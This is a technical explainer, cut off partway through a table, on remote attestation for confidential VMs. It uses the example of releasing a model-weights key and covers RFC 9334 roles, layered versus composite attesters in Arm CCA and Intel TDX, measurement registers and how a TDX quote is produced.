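# Layered and composite attesters in confidential computing: what Intel TDX and Arm CCA evidence proves

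## What a trusted execution environment is and how it proves what it runs

Confidential computing protects data while a processor is working on it. The processor sets aside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area for running code, with memory that the machine's operator is not meant to read or alter. A TEE can hold anything from part of one program to a whole virtual machine (VM), a software-defined computer that shares physical hardware with others. A TEE that holds a whole VM is called a confidential VM. Intel's technology for confidential VMs is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and Intel calls each one a Trust Domain. Arm's is the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), and Arm calls each one a Realm. AMD's is SEV-SNP.

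A remote customer cannot see any of this, and an ordinary virtual machine can send the same opening message as a confidential one. TEEs of this kind therefore provide remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a description of itself and the software it has loaded. The customer, or someone the customer relies on, checks that description before the customer sends anything secret.

### Why encryption on disk and on the wire is not enough

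The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, describes three states of data in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022): at rest on a disk, in transit over a network, and in use inside a running computer. Ordinary encryption protects data in the first two states, so someone who steals the disk or taps the network gets ciphertext. But to compute on the data, a program normally has to decrypt it into memory, and the decryption key has to be in memory too. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by computing on data that stays encrypted, but the Consortium rates its speed as low.

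On a rented server, somebody else controls the memory. The hypervisor, the program that starts virtual machines and divides the hardware among them, ordinarily has full access to each virtual machine's memory, as Intel explains in its introduction to TDX. Some customers have kept sensitive work out of the cloud because of this exposure, according to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency.

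Suppose a company has trained a language model and wants to serve it from a rented server with one confidential VM and eight GPUs. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, are encrypted on the server's disk. The company has kept the 32-byte key and must decide whether to send it. For scale, the test model in NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* has 397 billion parameters at 8 bits each, or roughly 400 gigabytes. Anyone with a copy of the encrypted weights and the key can decrypt the whole model, and the company cannot take the key back.

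Hardware like this is on sale. NVIDIA supports confidential computing across up to eight GPUs on its HGX B200 and B300 systems. For the older H100 and H200 systems, it offers a mode that puts eight GPUs and four switches inside one confidential VM. NVIDIA's container software requires all the GPUs on a host to be assigned to the same confidential VM, so no other customer's job runs on that host's GPUs. In NVIDIA's own tests on a B300 system with TDX, confidential computing reduced throughput per GPU by only 1.0% to 7.5%.

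### What a confidential VM isolates, and from whom

According to ANSSI, the processor decrypts data arriving from main memory with a key specific to the running workload, the workload computes on it inside the TEE, and the processor encrypts the results before they return to memory. No software on the host ever holds that key. Reshetova and Bilbao, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, list the VM's registers alongside its private memory as things to protect, since registers hold the values the program is working on.

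The host still creates the confidential VM, decides how much processor time and memory to give it, and can pause or destroy it. Arm describes CCA as separating managing resources from accessing them. A hosting company can therefore switch the model off at any time, which is why Reshetova and Bilbao leave denial of service out of their threat model. The host also carries all data between the VM and its disk or network, so the VM has to encrypt that data itself.

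The Consortium requires a TEE to prevent outsiders from viewing or changing the data in use and from changing the code. Keeping the code secret is optional, and ANSSI points out that a workload starts out unencrypted. The model owner therefore cannot put the weights key in the VM image, because the host could read it from the file. The host also loads the image, so it could load a different one with a back door. Reshetova and Bilbao treat the firmware, the kernel and the kernel's command line as untrusted until attestation has established what they are. The key therefore has to arrive after the VM has started and been checked.

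The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must behave correctly for these protections to hold. ANSSI splits it into the manufacturer's part (the processor, its memory controller and encryption engine, and their firmware) and the user's part (all the software inside the VM). The benefit is that the TCB no longer includes the hypervisor or the host's operating system. But ANSSI found that hosting companies often put their own firmware into the customer's VM, so the user's part can include code that the customer can neither inspect nor replace.

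A confidential VM is built to keep out other tenants on the server and an administrator who controls the hypervisor. The sources disagree about physical attacks. The Consortium counts "basic" ones as in scope, including pulling data from chilled memory chips and monitoring a bus, and excludes long or invasive ones, such as scraping a chip. ANSSI, writing three years later, reports that hardware vendors exclude all physical attacks from their security targets. It advises anyone who fears a targeted attack by the hosting company to rent from a company they trust or to buy the hardware. Because the vendors would have to fix any flaw, the model owner is better off planning on ANSSI's narrower scope. Neither document expects a TEE to survive an attacker who gets the keys at the chip factory.

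### Measurements, signatures, certificates and nonces

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. A measurement is a hash of code or configuration that the machine records where the measured code cannot change it. *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual workflow, in which developers compile and measure the program on their own premises, then move it to the untrusted machine. Their hash becomes the reference value, which is the measurement a checker expects.

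A match identifies the bytes that the machine measured, but does not show that they are free of bugs. ANSSI warns that the hardware does not measure memory pages that the VM adds after it starts, so a match does not cover those pages.

The measurement travels over a network that the host controls, so the host could replace it with the expected value. To prevent this, the hardware digitally signs the measurement with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature covers exactly those bytes. An attacker can generate a key pair too, so the checker also needs a certificate, which is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given party or device. Certificates form a chain in which the manufacturer's root key signs a certificate for a lower key, which signs one for the key in the machine. The checker needs to store only the root key in advance.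 In TDX, the signed package is called a quote, and Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* traces its certificate chain up to an Intel certificate authority.

A genuine signature can still be old. A hosting company could record good evidence on Monday, load altered software on Tuesday and replay Monday's recording. To prevent this, the checker first sends a nonce, a fresh number that nobody could have predicted, and the hardware signs it along with the rest of the evidence. (A signed timestamp would also work, but many TEEs lack a trustworthy clock.) Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334) that this proves only that the evidence was signed after the checker made the nonce, and the measurements in it may be much older.

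They give the arithmetic. Let NS be the time the checker sent the nonce and RG the time it finished its appraisal, both on the checker's clock. Let VG be the time the machine took the measurement and EG the time it signed, both on the machine's own clock. The evidence is fresh if

RG − NS < threshold,

while the measurement itself is recent only if

(RG − NS) + (EG − VG) < threshold.

If the threshold is one minute, the whole exchange takes three seconds, and the VM booted nine days ago, the evidence passes the first test and fails the second. The second test also works only if the checker trusts the machine to report the gap between its own two clock readings. A nine-day-old hash of the boot image may still be acceptable, because the VM did boot that image, but it doesn't show what has happened inside the running VM since then.

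### The roles in RFC 9334

Vendors name the parties to attestation in their own ways. RFC 9334 is an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, so it binds nobody, but it supplies a common vocabulary. Its main roles fit the rented server like this:

| Role | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence, a set of claims about itself | The rented server |
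| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and issues an attestation result | A checking service, run by the owner or by a firm such as Intel |
| Relying party | Applies its own policy to the result, then acts | The owner's key server |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | The makers of the CPU and the GPUs |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the values to compare with the evidence | The chip makers for firmware, the owner for the VM image |

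One party may hold several roles, and software often combines them. Trustee, an open-source package that NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes, has one service that hands out keys, another that verifies evidence and a third that stores reference values. Trustee refuses requests by default, so NVIDIA's tutorial has the reader check the installation by requesting a secret from an ordinary computer with no TEE and confirming that the request is refused.

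An endorsement usually takes the form of a manufacturer's certificate. A certificate chain that ends at Intel establishes that a genuine Intel processor signed the quote, but not whose processor it is or where it is. The model owner may need to know that too, like the enterprise in an example from Birkholz and colleagues that would let only the healthy laptops it owns onto its network, not every healthy laptop of a certain make. A policy can compare evidence with reference values by requiring an exact match, a value within a range or membership of a list, so an owner might insist on one exact VM image but accept any of several firmware versions.

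Inside the attester, RFC 9334 distinguishes the target environment, which the claims describe, from the attesting environment, which collects those claims and normally signs them. The two need to be isolated from each other, because software that could reach the signing key could sign false claims about itself. For a Trust Domain, the domain is the target environment, and the processor hardware and a separate signing program make up the attesting environment. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) stores measurements and keys but relies on other software to supply the measurements, so Birkholz and colleagues count the TPM and that software together as the attesting environment. An attester may also stack several such pairs in layers, and a machine with GPUs may contain several attesters.

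RFC 9334 also distinguishes trustworthiness, which is a quality of the other system, from trust, which is a choice somebody makes about that system. Evidence helps the model owner judge whether the server is trustworthy, and sending the key is a choice to trust it. Two companies could receive identical evidence from the same server and reasonably choose differently if one plans to publish its weights next month and the other's business depends on keeping its weights secret.

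The model owner's problem is one of the document's use cases. A manufacturer sells devices that contain a machine-learning model and wants to keep the model secret from attackers, possibly including the customer who bought the device. A protected environment in the device goes through attestation with the manufacturer's service, which then releases either the model or a key to an encrypted copy already on the device. With a rented server, the model owner is the customer rather than the seller, but the model must still be protected from the person who has the machine.

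### Passport and background check

RFC 9334 describes two routes from evidence to decision. One works like a passport, which a citizen gets from an agency and then shows at the border:

1. The confidential VM gets a nonce from the verifier, and the hardware signs evidence that includes it.
2. The VM sends the evidence to the verifier.
3. The verifier appraises it and returns a signed attestation result.
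4. The VM passes the result on to the owner's key server.
5. The key server checks the verifier's signature, applies the owner's policy, and sends the key or refuses.

The other works like an employer's background check on an applicant:

1. The VM requests the key, and the key server answers with a nonce.
2. The hardware signs evidence that includes the nonce, and the VM sends it to the key server. The evidence can also carry a public key, with which the key server can later encrypt the weights key.
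3. The key server forwards the evidence to the verifier without having to parse it.
4. The verifier appraises it and returns the result to the key server.
5. The key server applies the owner's policy, and sends the key or refuses.

According to Intel's *Attestation patterns*, the guide to its verifier service, key release works with either a passport or a background check. A sample program from Intel (2024) uses the passport. A VM can save work by showing the same passport to several relying parties, but the result ages in the meantime. Birkholz and colleagues add a second nonce, from the relying party, to limit that age. In a background check, the key server measures freshness from its own request. A background check therefore seems the better default for releasing a single key that the owner can never take back.

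Step 5 is important because Intel's service returns a signed token unless an error occurs, even when the evidence matches none of the customer's policies. The token lists which policies matched and which did not. A key server that checked only the signature would release the key even to a machine whose evidence matched no policy.

Intel's guide also overstates what the nonce proves. Whoever receives a nonce can pass it to a second machine and return that machine's evidence. The right nonce in the evidence therefore doesn't prove to the relying party that the attester is the one that received the challenge, although the guide concludes that it does.

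Both routes assume that the owner has a reason to trust the verifier. RFC 9334 allows a relying party to demand evidence from the verifier before accepting its results. Trust also depends on who runs the key server. ANSSI notes that hosting companies commonly offer to manage the customer's keys, and a customer who accepts is still trusting the hosting company. Using a separate provider avoids this, but an outage at either company, or on the link between them, then stops the service.

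### The owner's questions

Before releasing the 32-byte key, the owner has to work out which component signed each piece of evidence and who vouches for that component's signing key. The owner also has to check that the measurements match the image they built and that the firmware has the latest fixes. If an attacker has already broken one layer of software, or extracted a signing key from one chip, the owner needs to know how much of the evidence is still reliable. The GPUs produce their own evidence, and the owner needs to know that it comes from the eight attached to this VM and not from eight healthy ones in another rack. Because the key will travel over a network connection, the owner must also confirm that the confidential VM in the evidence is at the other end. If every check passes, the owner still has to decide whether that is enough to risk this particular model.

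## Telling a layered attester from a composite one

The owner of the model weights must first find out which parts of the rented server can attest, and whether any of them attests to another. RFC 9334 names two arrangements. In a layered attester, each nested environment measures the next as the machine starts. A composite device contains several attesters, each with its own evidence, and a verifier has to appraise all of it. People who write specifications for confidential VMs disagree on whether Arm CCA is layered or composite, and some are credited on documents that take opposite sides. The owner therefore has to check what the hardware does, even if a vendor's document uses one of these terms.

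### ROM, bootloader and kernel

Birkholz and colleagues explain layered attestation with a device that has three parts: a BIOS in read-only memory (ROM), which is the first program to run at power-on, then a bootloader, then an operating system kernel. The device starts in this order:

1. The BIOS measures the bootloader. It either signs the measurement or stores it where the bootloader cannot alter it.
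2. The BIOS starts the bootloader, which becomes the attesting environment for the next layer.
3. The bootloader picks a kernel, measures it and starts it.

The final evidence has two sets of claims. The BIOS signs the claims about the bootloader, and the bootloader signs the claims about the kernel. Nothing on the device measures the BIOS, so an endorser has to vouch for it. If the kernel also measured an application, the evidence would have a third set.

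Birkholz and colleagues call the handover in step 2 the defining feature of layered attestation. Because of it, a verifier has to check the evidence from the bottom layer up, since a good result at one layer can't be trusted if the layer below it failed. Suppose an attacker installs a bootloader that starts a kernel with a back door but reports the hash of the approved kernel. The claims about the kernel match the reference value, and the signature on them is valid. Only the BIOS's measurement of the bootloader fails to match its reference value.

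The example does not cover where the bootloader gets its signing key. Unless that key is tied to the bootloader that the BIOS measured, an attacker could combine BIOS claims from a healthy device with kernel claims from a broken one. Layering can also work with one signature if the BIOS stores the bootloader's hash in protected memory instead of signing it, because a single component can then sign everything later.

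### A router with several slots

A carrier-grade router, a chassis with several slots, is an example of a composite device. Each slot has an attesting environment that collects claims about the slot's own boot and generates evidence. Only the main slot can reach the verifier. The other slots send their evidence to the main slot over links inside the router, and the main slot passes on the evidence for the whole router, including its own evidence about the router's layout. Every slot is therefore an attester, and the main slot is the lead attester. Network operators also connect several such routers and manage them as one. Each router is then an attester and the main router is the lead attester, so a composite device can contain other composite devices.

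In this example the main slot does not measure the other slots' software before that software starts, so even a perfect measurement of the main slot shows nothing about the software in slot 4. The verifier needs slot 4's own evidence, as well as information showing that slot 4 exists. *Taxonomy of Composite Attesters* (Richardson, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a car in which each wheel is a separate component. A car with three wheels fails even if all three are in good condition, and a car with five might pass if one of them is in the spare holder. The owner's verifier likewise has to check the number of GPUs.

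Richardson and colleagues point out that RFC 9334 is vague about whether each attesting environment signs its own evidence, and about whether the lead attester forwards that evidence or appraises it first. A router fits the definition if every slot signs its own evidence and the main slot only forwards it. It also fits if the slots pass unsigned claims to the main slot, which signs them all, so the verifier relies on the main slot for everything. In *Composite Attesters*, slides for an IETF meeting, Richardson, Birkholz and Deshpande called the RFC's diagram accurate but said it missed the variety of real compositions, and that this had made communication difficult.

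Nothing stops one machine from being both. A slot can boot in layers, and RFC 9334 allows any combination of the two arrangements.

### Two readings of Arm CCA

CCA evidence describes a platform and the Realm running on it. *Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture Reference Attestation Token* (Frost, Fossati and Mandyam, 2026) describes two attesting components. Hardware Enforced Security (HES), an isolated root of trust, attests to the platform's identity, configuration and firmware. The Realm Management Monitor (RMM), the firmware that manages Realms, attests to each Realm's initial memory and to any further measurements that code in the Realm provides. The HES signs the platform's claims with the CCA Platform Attestation Key (CPAK). In "delegated" mode, the RMM signs the Realm's claims with a separate Realm Attestation Key (RAK). In "direct" mode, the Realm's claims have no separate signature,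 and the HES signs a hash of them.

Frost, Fossati and Mandyam call both modes a layered attester with exactly two layers, platform and Realm. Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden who builds formal models of attestation, classifies CCA as composite. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) gave Arm CCA as its example of a composite attester and Intel TDX as its example of a layered one. Two months later, *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) gave the same examples.

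The distinction goes back to *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms* (2024), by Sardar, Fossati, Frost and Shale Xiong. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Confidential Computing Attestation Mechanisms* summarizes that paper, attributing a "layered structure" to TDX and saying that attestation in CCA "comprises multiple Attesters". Slides by Sardar (2024) that cite the paper are consistent with this summary, as their table of CCA results has separate rows for a Platform attester and a Realm attester.

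Simon Frost of Arm and Thomas Fossati of Linaro co-wrote both the 2024 paper and the 2026 draft that calls CCA layered. Neither co-wrote the 2026 talks that use "composite". They may have changed their minds, or never taken "multiple attesters" to rule out layers. Either way, the disagreement can't come from one side not knowing the hardware.

The composite reading has a good argument behind it. Sardar, Fossati and Frost, in *SoK*, a poster on attestation in confidential computing, draw a Platform Attester and a Realm Attester, each with its own target environment, attesting environment and key. That is what RFC 9334 requires of a sub-entity in a composite device. The verifier receives two pieces of evidence and has to check the binding between them. Treating them separately also helped with the analysis. In Sardar's 2024 results, the integrity of the evidence and the secrecy of the keys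 held for both attesters, but freshness held only for the Realm. One verdict on CCA as a whole would have hidden that. (A likely reason is that in delegated mode the RMM asks for the platform's evidence with a hash of the RAK, and that hash need not change from one challenge to the next.)

The argument for layers is that the platform's claims cover the RMM. A bootloader measures the platform's firmware, including the RMM, and the HES stores the results. The RMM then runs and measures Realms, which is the same staging as in the ROM example. The RMM also depends on the HES for its key. The HES derives the RAK, passes it to the RMM over a trusted channel, and includes a hash of the public half in the platform's evidence. Nothing in the router example has the main slot making keys for the others. Even the poster's model assumes a secure channel for passing the RAK from the HES to the RMM.

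"Layered" seems to fit CCA better than "composite" under RFC 9334. Having two signatures doesn't make CCA composite, because the RFC's ROM example of a layered attester has two as well. The case for "composite" is weaker still in direct mode, where only the CPAK signs. The term has some basis, because a verifier has to appraise both halves of CCA. But one could say the same of the BIOS and bootloader in the ROM example, so the RFC's two definitions overlap.

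TDX does not fit perfectly either. Sardar (2024) traces the steps in a talk on the paper. The TDX module, Intel's firmware for managing Trust Domains, hashes its information about the domain and requests a report from the CPU. The CPU returns a report covering this hash and the state of the platform, protected by a message authentication code (MAC), a keyed checksum that only a holder of the secret key can produce or check. A quoting enclave, a separate program in its own small TEE, has the CPU check the MAC and then signs the whole package. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes the resulting quote as containing measurements of both TDX's trusted computing base and the software in the domain.

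It is reasonable to call TDX layered, in contrast to delegated CCA, because one signature covers claims about nested environments. But RFC 9334's term "layered" fits TDX only approximately. The quoting enclave did not measure or start the domain; it checks a report produced elsewhere and then signs it. This check relies on local attestation, in which the CPU authenticates a report to another component on the same machine. According to the poster, RFC 9334 leaves local attestation out of scope and so "cannot express Intel's attestation mechanisms".

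Richardson and colleagues, again including Fossati, come close to reconciling the two readings of CCA. They draw delegated CCA much as the poster does, with the RAK in a Realm box and the CPAK in a platform box, but add an arrow labelled "depends-on" from the Realm to the platform. They define that arrow as a chain of trust between two adjacent attesters within a layered attester. On this account, CCA has two attesters and is still layered.

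### Stacked attestation and the umbrella term

Evidence can also contain another verifier's conclusions. For example, the rented server might send its GPUs' evidence to the GPU maker's verifier, get back a signed attestation result, and include that result in the evidence for the owner's verifier. Richardson and colleagues call this stacked attestation and stress that it differs from layered attestation, which produces a single set of evidence with claims about different layers.

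With layered evidence, the owner's verifier receives claims about every layer and can compare them with the owner's reference values. With stacked evidence, it receives a verdict on the GPUs, so it has to check the verdict's signature and determine whether to trust the issuer. If the GPU maker's policy accepts a firmware version that the owner would refuse, the owner may not learn this from the verdict. The inner verifier can also run inside the server. Its software must then be measured too, and Richardson and colleagues suggest reporting claims about it in the lead attester's evidence.

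The phrase "a single set" is ambiguous for delegated CCA, which sends two separately signed tokens in one wrapper. Frost and colleagues count this as one piece of evidence, but it counts as two in the poster. CCA is not stacked under either reading, because neither token is an attestation result.

The glossary in *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a "composite attester" as a composite device, a layered attester, or any combination of these. "Composite device", RFC 9334's term, keeps its narrower meaning. Under this definition, TDX and CCA are both composite attesters as well as layered ones.

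Their reason is that the platform usually comes from one company and the workload from another, and a supplier may not want to show its reference values to a single verifier that checks everything. The abstract of a FOSDEM talk, *Challenges of Remote Attestation for Confidential Computing Workloads*, likewise describes the workload and the platform as separate attesters in both TDX and CCA, because they have separate supply chains. In the slides, Deshpande (2026), an engineer at Arm, calls the CPU a layered attester and confidential computing a composite use case. The two descriptions are consistent for deciding who should check what, since a layer and a plug-in card each need a verifier competent to check it.

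With this wider meaning, "composite" no longer indicates whether one part measured another. Verification can be split up without the wider meaning. *TrustMee* (2026) does so while keeping "layered" for nested attesting environments and "composite" for evidence from several attesters. Its example uses Kata, software that runs containers inside virtual machines. One program checks the Kata policy and its link to the confidential VM, and passes the hardware evidence to a separate program for TDX or SEV-SNP. In *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (2026), Will Thomas and colleagues replace the hardware under their layered design with SEV-SNP and find that the same design rules still help. In both papers, "layered" describes how the parts fit together, regardless of which company made the chip.

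None of these usages is a standard, and they do not have equal standing. RFC 9334 is a finished document with IETF consensus. The multiple-verifier draft by Deshpande and colleagues was an individual proposal in February 2026. The IETF's RATS working group had adopted it by May, which commits the group to working on the text but not to agreeing with it. The CCA draft by Frost and colleagues, last revised in March 2026, is an individual proposal. Both drafts have expired (the multiple-verifier draft on 6 November and the CCA draft on 3 September), so anyone who relies on them should look for a newer revision. Richardson and colleagues emptied their taxonomy in the August 2026 revision, called what remained a "tombstone", and moved the work to the working group's wiki. Anyone citing its definitions of layered and stacked attestation therefore needs to cite the March revision.

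### A procedure that works whatever the label

An owner can get the useful information by answering the same questions about any machine:

1. Which components collect claims about something else, and what does each one describe? These are the attesting environments and their targets.
2. Which keys sign evidence, which component holds each key, and who certifies it? Some claims may have no signature of their own.
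3. What measures what, and does it do so before the measured code starts? Draw an arrow from each measurer to its target. A component that no arrow reaches needs an endorsement from its maker.
4. What binds the pieces together? It might be a hash of one component's key inside another's evidence, a lead attester's signature over the whole collection, or nothing at all.
5. Who supplies the reference values for each target?

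The arrows from step 3 largely determine which term applies. A machine is layered in RFC 9334's sense if they all trace back to one starting point, and a composite device if they have several starting points that do not measure one another. Each starting point in a composite device may have layers above it. Deshpande's slides similarly describe a machine with GPUs as a system with multiple roots of trust. By this test, CCA is layered even though it may use two signing keys.

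| System | Attesting environments | Signing keys | What measures what | What binds the pieces | Reference values from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROM example | BIOS; bootloader | One for each | BIOS measures bootloader; bootloader measures kernel | BIOS's measurement of the bootloader; RFC's example gives no link to the bootloader's key | Suppliers of the BIOS, bootloader and kernel |
| Router | One in each slot | RFC leaves this open | Each slot measures its own boot; main slot reports the layout | Main slot's evidence for the whole router | Probably each slot's maker |
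| Intel TDX | CPU and TDX module, with the quoting enclave as signer | Quoting enclave's key, which a key with an Intel certificate vouches for | CPU reports on the platform; TDX module reports on the Trust Domain | CPU's MAC, then one signature over the quote | Intel for the platform; VM's owner for the image |
| Arm CCA | HES (with the bootloader); RMM | CPAK; also RAK in delegated mode | Bootloader measures firmware, including the RMM; RMM measures the Realm | Hash of the RAK or of the Realm's claims in the platform's evidence | Platform's suppliers; Realm's owner |
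| CPU with GPUs | Those of the CPU; at least one in each GPU | CPU's keys; one or more for each GPU | CPU side measures the VM; each GPU measures its own firmware | Depends on the product | CPU maker; GPU maker; VM's owner |

For CCA, the procedure reveals a component that the two-layer description omits. Frost and colleagues name the HES as the bottom attesting environment, but in their account of the boot, the main bootloader measures each piece of firmware and the HES stores the measurements it receives. The bootloader therefore belongs with the HES, just as the software that sends measurements to a TPM belongs with the TPM. Yet the diagram in the CCA draft puts the bootloaders among the things the platform's claims describe. The owner should list the bootloader as both a measurer and a target, and ask what measured it.

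The TDX entry has two keys because the quoting enclave's key must be certified with another key. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) explains that Intel issues a certificate for each platform's Provisioning Certification Key. In Sardar's model of TDX, another enclave uses this key to certify the quoting enclave's key.

Leaving a component off the list of trusted components can undermine the whole analysis. A 2021 Intel white paper included a diagram of TDX's claimed trusted computing base, which showed Intel's certificate authorities, two enclaves and the Trust Domain. Sardar and co-authors also modelled the CPU, the TDX module and the initialization phase, in which the machine sets up its attestation keys. They found that Intel's claimed base did not ensure the integrity or freshness of the evidence or the secrecy of the keys, while the base they proposed ensured all three. Sardar reported the problem,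 and Intel replaced the diagram. Customers should therefore not expect to get a reliable list from a vendor's marketing material.

Finding the reference values takes some work even for a single vendor's architecture. The Internet-Draft *Arm CCA Endorsements* (2026) covers the reference values and key material that a verifier needs for CCA evidence. Arm designs the architecture, but other companies build the chips, so the owner has to find out who supplies the values for their platform. The owner's build process supplies the values for the Realm's image.

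Richardson and colleagues explain that, on modern hardware, the CPU can't make the whole server one layered attester by measuring the GPUs. On old expansion buses, the CPU could read a card's memory directly, so it could collect claims about the card without the card's help. PCIe, the usual connection for a GPU, does not give that access. The card's own firmware handles the CPU's requests, and malicious firmware could return the expected values. So each GPU needs its own attesting environment, and a server with one CPU and eight GPUs has at least nine starting points.

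The binding between those starting points is the least settled entry in the table. A lead attester could collect the evidence and sign the collection, but an owner can't assume that every server has one. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026) has a category for composite devices with multiple top-level attesters. Deshpande's slides list these open problems: how to bind the evidence from separate components, how to establish which workload may run with which platform, and who owns the policy for the combination.

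## Checking an Intel TDX quote

A TDX quote describes the rented server's processor, Intel's firmware, and the Trust Domain (TD) that will receive the weights key. None of its fields describes a GPU. Several components write values into the quote, and some of those components are much easier for an attacker to corrupt than others. The owner therefore needs to know where each value came from before comparing it with an expected value.

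### Loading the TDX module

The TDX module manages TDs from its own processor mode, Secure Arbitration Mode (SEAM), in a range of memory that the hypervisor cannot read or write. Untrusted software on the host starts the loading, so the processor has to make sure that only a genuine module gets in. Google engineers reviewed TDX with Intel's help in 2025, and Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, describe these steps:

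1. A routine called MCHECK, which runs as part of a microcode update, checks the platform's configuration, including the register that marks out the protected range.
2. A first loader, which the processor authenticates, verifies and loads a second one.
3. The second loader stays in the protected range. It verifies and loads the TDX module, and can later replace it with a newer version.

The attesting environment here is the processor together with its loaders, and the target is the module, whose hash appears in the quote as MRSEAM. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* calls the module "CPU-attested". MCHECK is undocumented and closed-source, and even Google's reviewers did not have its code, so the owner can rely only on Intel's account of what it does.

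### MRTD and the initial memory

The hypervisor builds a TD by calling the TDX module to add memory pages one at a time. For each page, the module hashes a label and the page's address into a running SHA-384 measurement. The hypervisor then calls the module to measure the page's contents in 256-byte blocks, which takes 16 calls for a 4,096-byte page. Once the hypervisor finalizes the build, the module accepts no more changes, and the 48-byte measurement becomes the TD's MRTD. In this step, the module is the attesting environment and the TD's initial memory is the target.

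The hypervisor chooses the pages and can leave a page's contents out of the measurement, but the module has already recorded that page's address, so the final MRTD won't match a reference value that the owner computed with the contents included.

MRTD usually covers the TD's virtual firmware, which is in the initial pages, but not the kernel and applications, which are loaded later. ANSSI found that hosting companies often supply this firmware, so an owner who checks only MRTD may have verified the hosting company's code and none of their own.

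### The runtime registers

Measurements of the later software go into four runtime measurement registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3. A patch on the Linux kernel mailing list (2025) compares them to a TPM's registers for boot measurements. By convention, the firmware records its own configuration in RTMR0, and the kernel, the initial RAM disk and the boot parameters in RTMR1. The operating system records applications in RTMR2, and RTMR3 is available to the workload owner. The hardware does not enforce this division, and the exact contents vary. Intel advises verifiers to ask the firmware vendor about RTMR0 and RTMR1, and the operating system vendor about RTMR2.

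The attesting environment for the RTMRs is inside the TD. The firmware measures the kernel into RTMR1, so RTMR1 is only as reliable as the firmware, which is itself measured in MRTD. A verifier therefore has to check MRTD first, just as it has to check the bootloader before the kernel in RFC 9334's ROM example.

Each register starts as 48 zero bytes. Software in the TD cannot write a value into it directly and can only ask the TDX module to extend it:

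new RTMR = SHA384(old RTMR ‖ value)

Here ‖ joins two strings of bytes, and the value is 48 bytes long, typically the SHA-384 hash of whatever the software has measured. Suppose the firmware records the kernel's hash *k* and then the hash *p* of the boot parameters. The register goes through these states:

- at the start: 0
- after the kernel: SHA384(0 ‖ *k*)
- after the parameters: SHA384(SHA384(0 ‖ *k*) ‖ *p*)

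If the firmware recorded the parameters first, the result would be SHA384(SHA384(0 ‖ *p*) ‖ *k*), which is a different string. The effect of order is easier to see with a toy rule in place of SHA-384, one that multiplies the old value by 7, adds the new one, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. If *k* is 5 and *p* is 8, recording the kernel first takes the register from 0 to 5 and then to 43, while recording the parameters first takes it from 0 to 8 and then to 61.

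The toy rule is not secure. An attacker who loaded a bad kernel with the hash 6 could record 1 as the parameters and still reach 43, because 7 × 6 + 1 = 43. With SHA-384, nobody knows a practical way to find such a value. So once the firmware has recorded a bad kernel, later software can add to the register but can't make it match the expected result.

The same property makes the register hard to interpret, because nobody can recover *k* and *p* from the final 48 bytes. A verifier that accepts exactly one kernel and one set of parameters can calculate the expected value in advance. But if a boot has ten events, each with two acceptable versions, there are 1,024 acceptable final values. The TD therefore sends an event log, which lists the recorded values in order. The verifier applies the extend formula to the list, confirms that the result equals the signed RTMR, and then checks each entry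 against 20 reference values.

The log needs no signature, because if an entry is changed, missing or reordered, replaying the log gives a result that doesn't match the quote. This check protects only the hashes, so the verifier should rely on an entry's hash and not on a label beside it, such as "kernel".

### From a report to a signed quote

A program in the TD starts the process by choosing 64 bytes of its own, called REPORTDATA, which will normally include the verifier's nonce. Intel's *Trust Domain at Runtime* gives the commands for Linux: the program writes those bytes to one file and reads the finished quote from another. Between the two, according to the manual for Intel's quote libraries, Intel (2023), the following happens:

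1. The TD's kernel passes REPORTDATA to the TDX module, which collects MRTD, the RTMRs and the TD's settings.
2. The module runs a processor instruction, SEAMREPORT. The CPU adds the module's own hash and version numbers, and protects the whole with a MAC (a keyed checksum). The result is a TD report.
3. The TD sends the report to a service on the host, which hands it to the quoting enclave.
4. The quoting enclave runs another instruction, EVERIFYREPORT2, to have the CPU check the MAC. If the MAC is correct, the enclave signs the report, which turns it into a quote.

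The MAC covers a header that contains REPORTDATA, a hash of the data about the module, and a hash of the data about the TD. Changing any of this data breaks the MAC, so the host can carry the report but cannot edit it undetected. A remote verifier would need the CPU's secret key to check the MAC, and the CPU never releases that key because anyone who had it could forge reports. The quoting enclave therefore replaces the MAC with a signature that anyone can check.

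The quoting enclave runs outside the TD, in Software Guard Extensions (SGX), Intel's older technology for protecting part of a program. The host therefore needs SGX even if all its customers use TDX. Within the attesting environment, the enclave only checks and signs.

The quoting enclave needs a certificate for its signing key before it signs its first quote. It generates the key pair and puts a hash of the public key, along with its own identity, into an SGX report. A second Intel enclave, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, confirms that this report comes from the same platform and signs it with the platform's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). A verifier can therefore follow a chain from Intel's root certificate to an intermediate certificate, the PCK certificate, the quoting enclave's report, the enclave's signing key and the quote.

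### The fields in the quote

A version 4 quote has a 48-byte header, a 584-byte body, and then the signature with its supporting certificates. The body contains these fields:

| Field | Bytes | Contents | Comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE_TCB_SVN | 16 | Security version numbers of TDX's components | CPU |
| MRSEAM | 48 | Hash of the TDX module | CPU |
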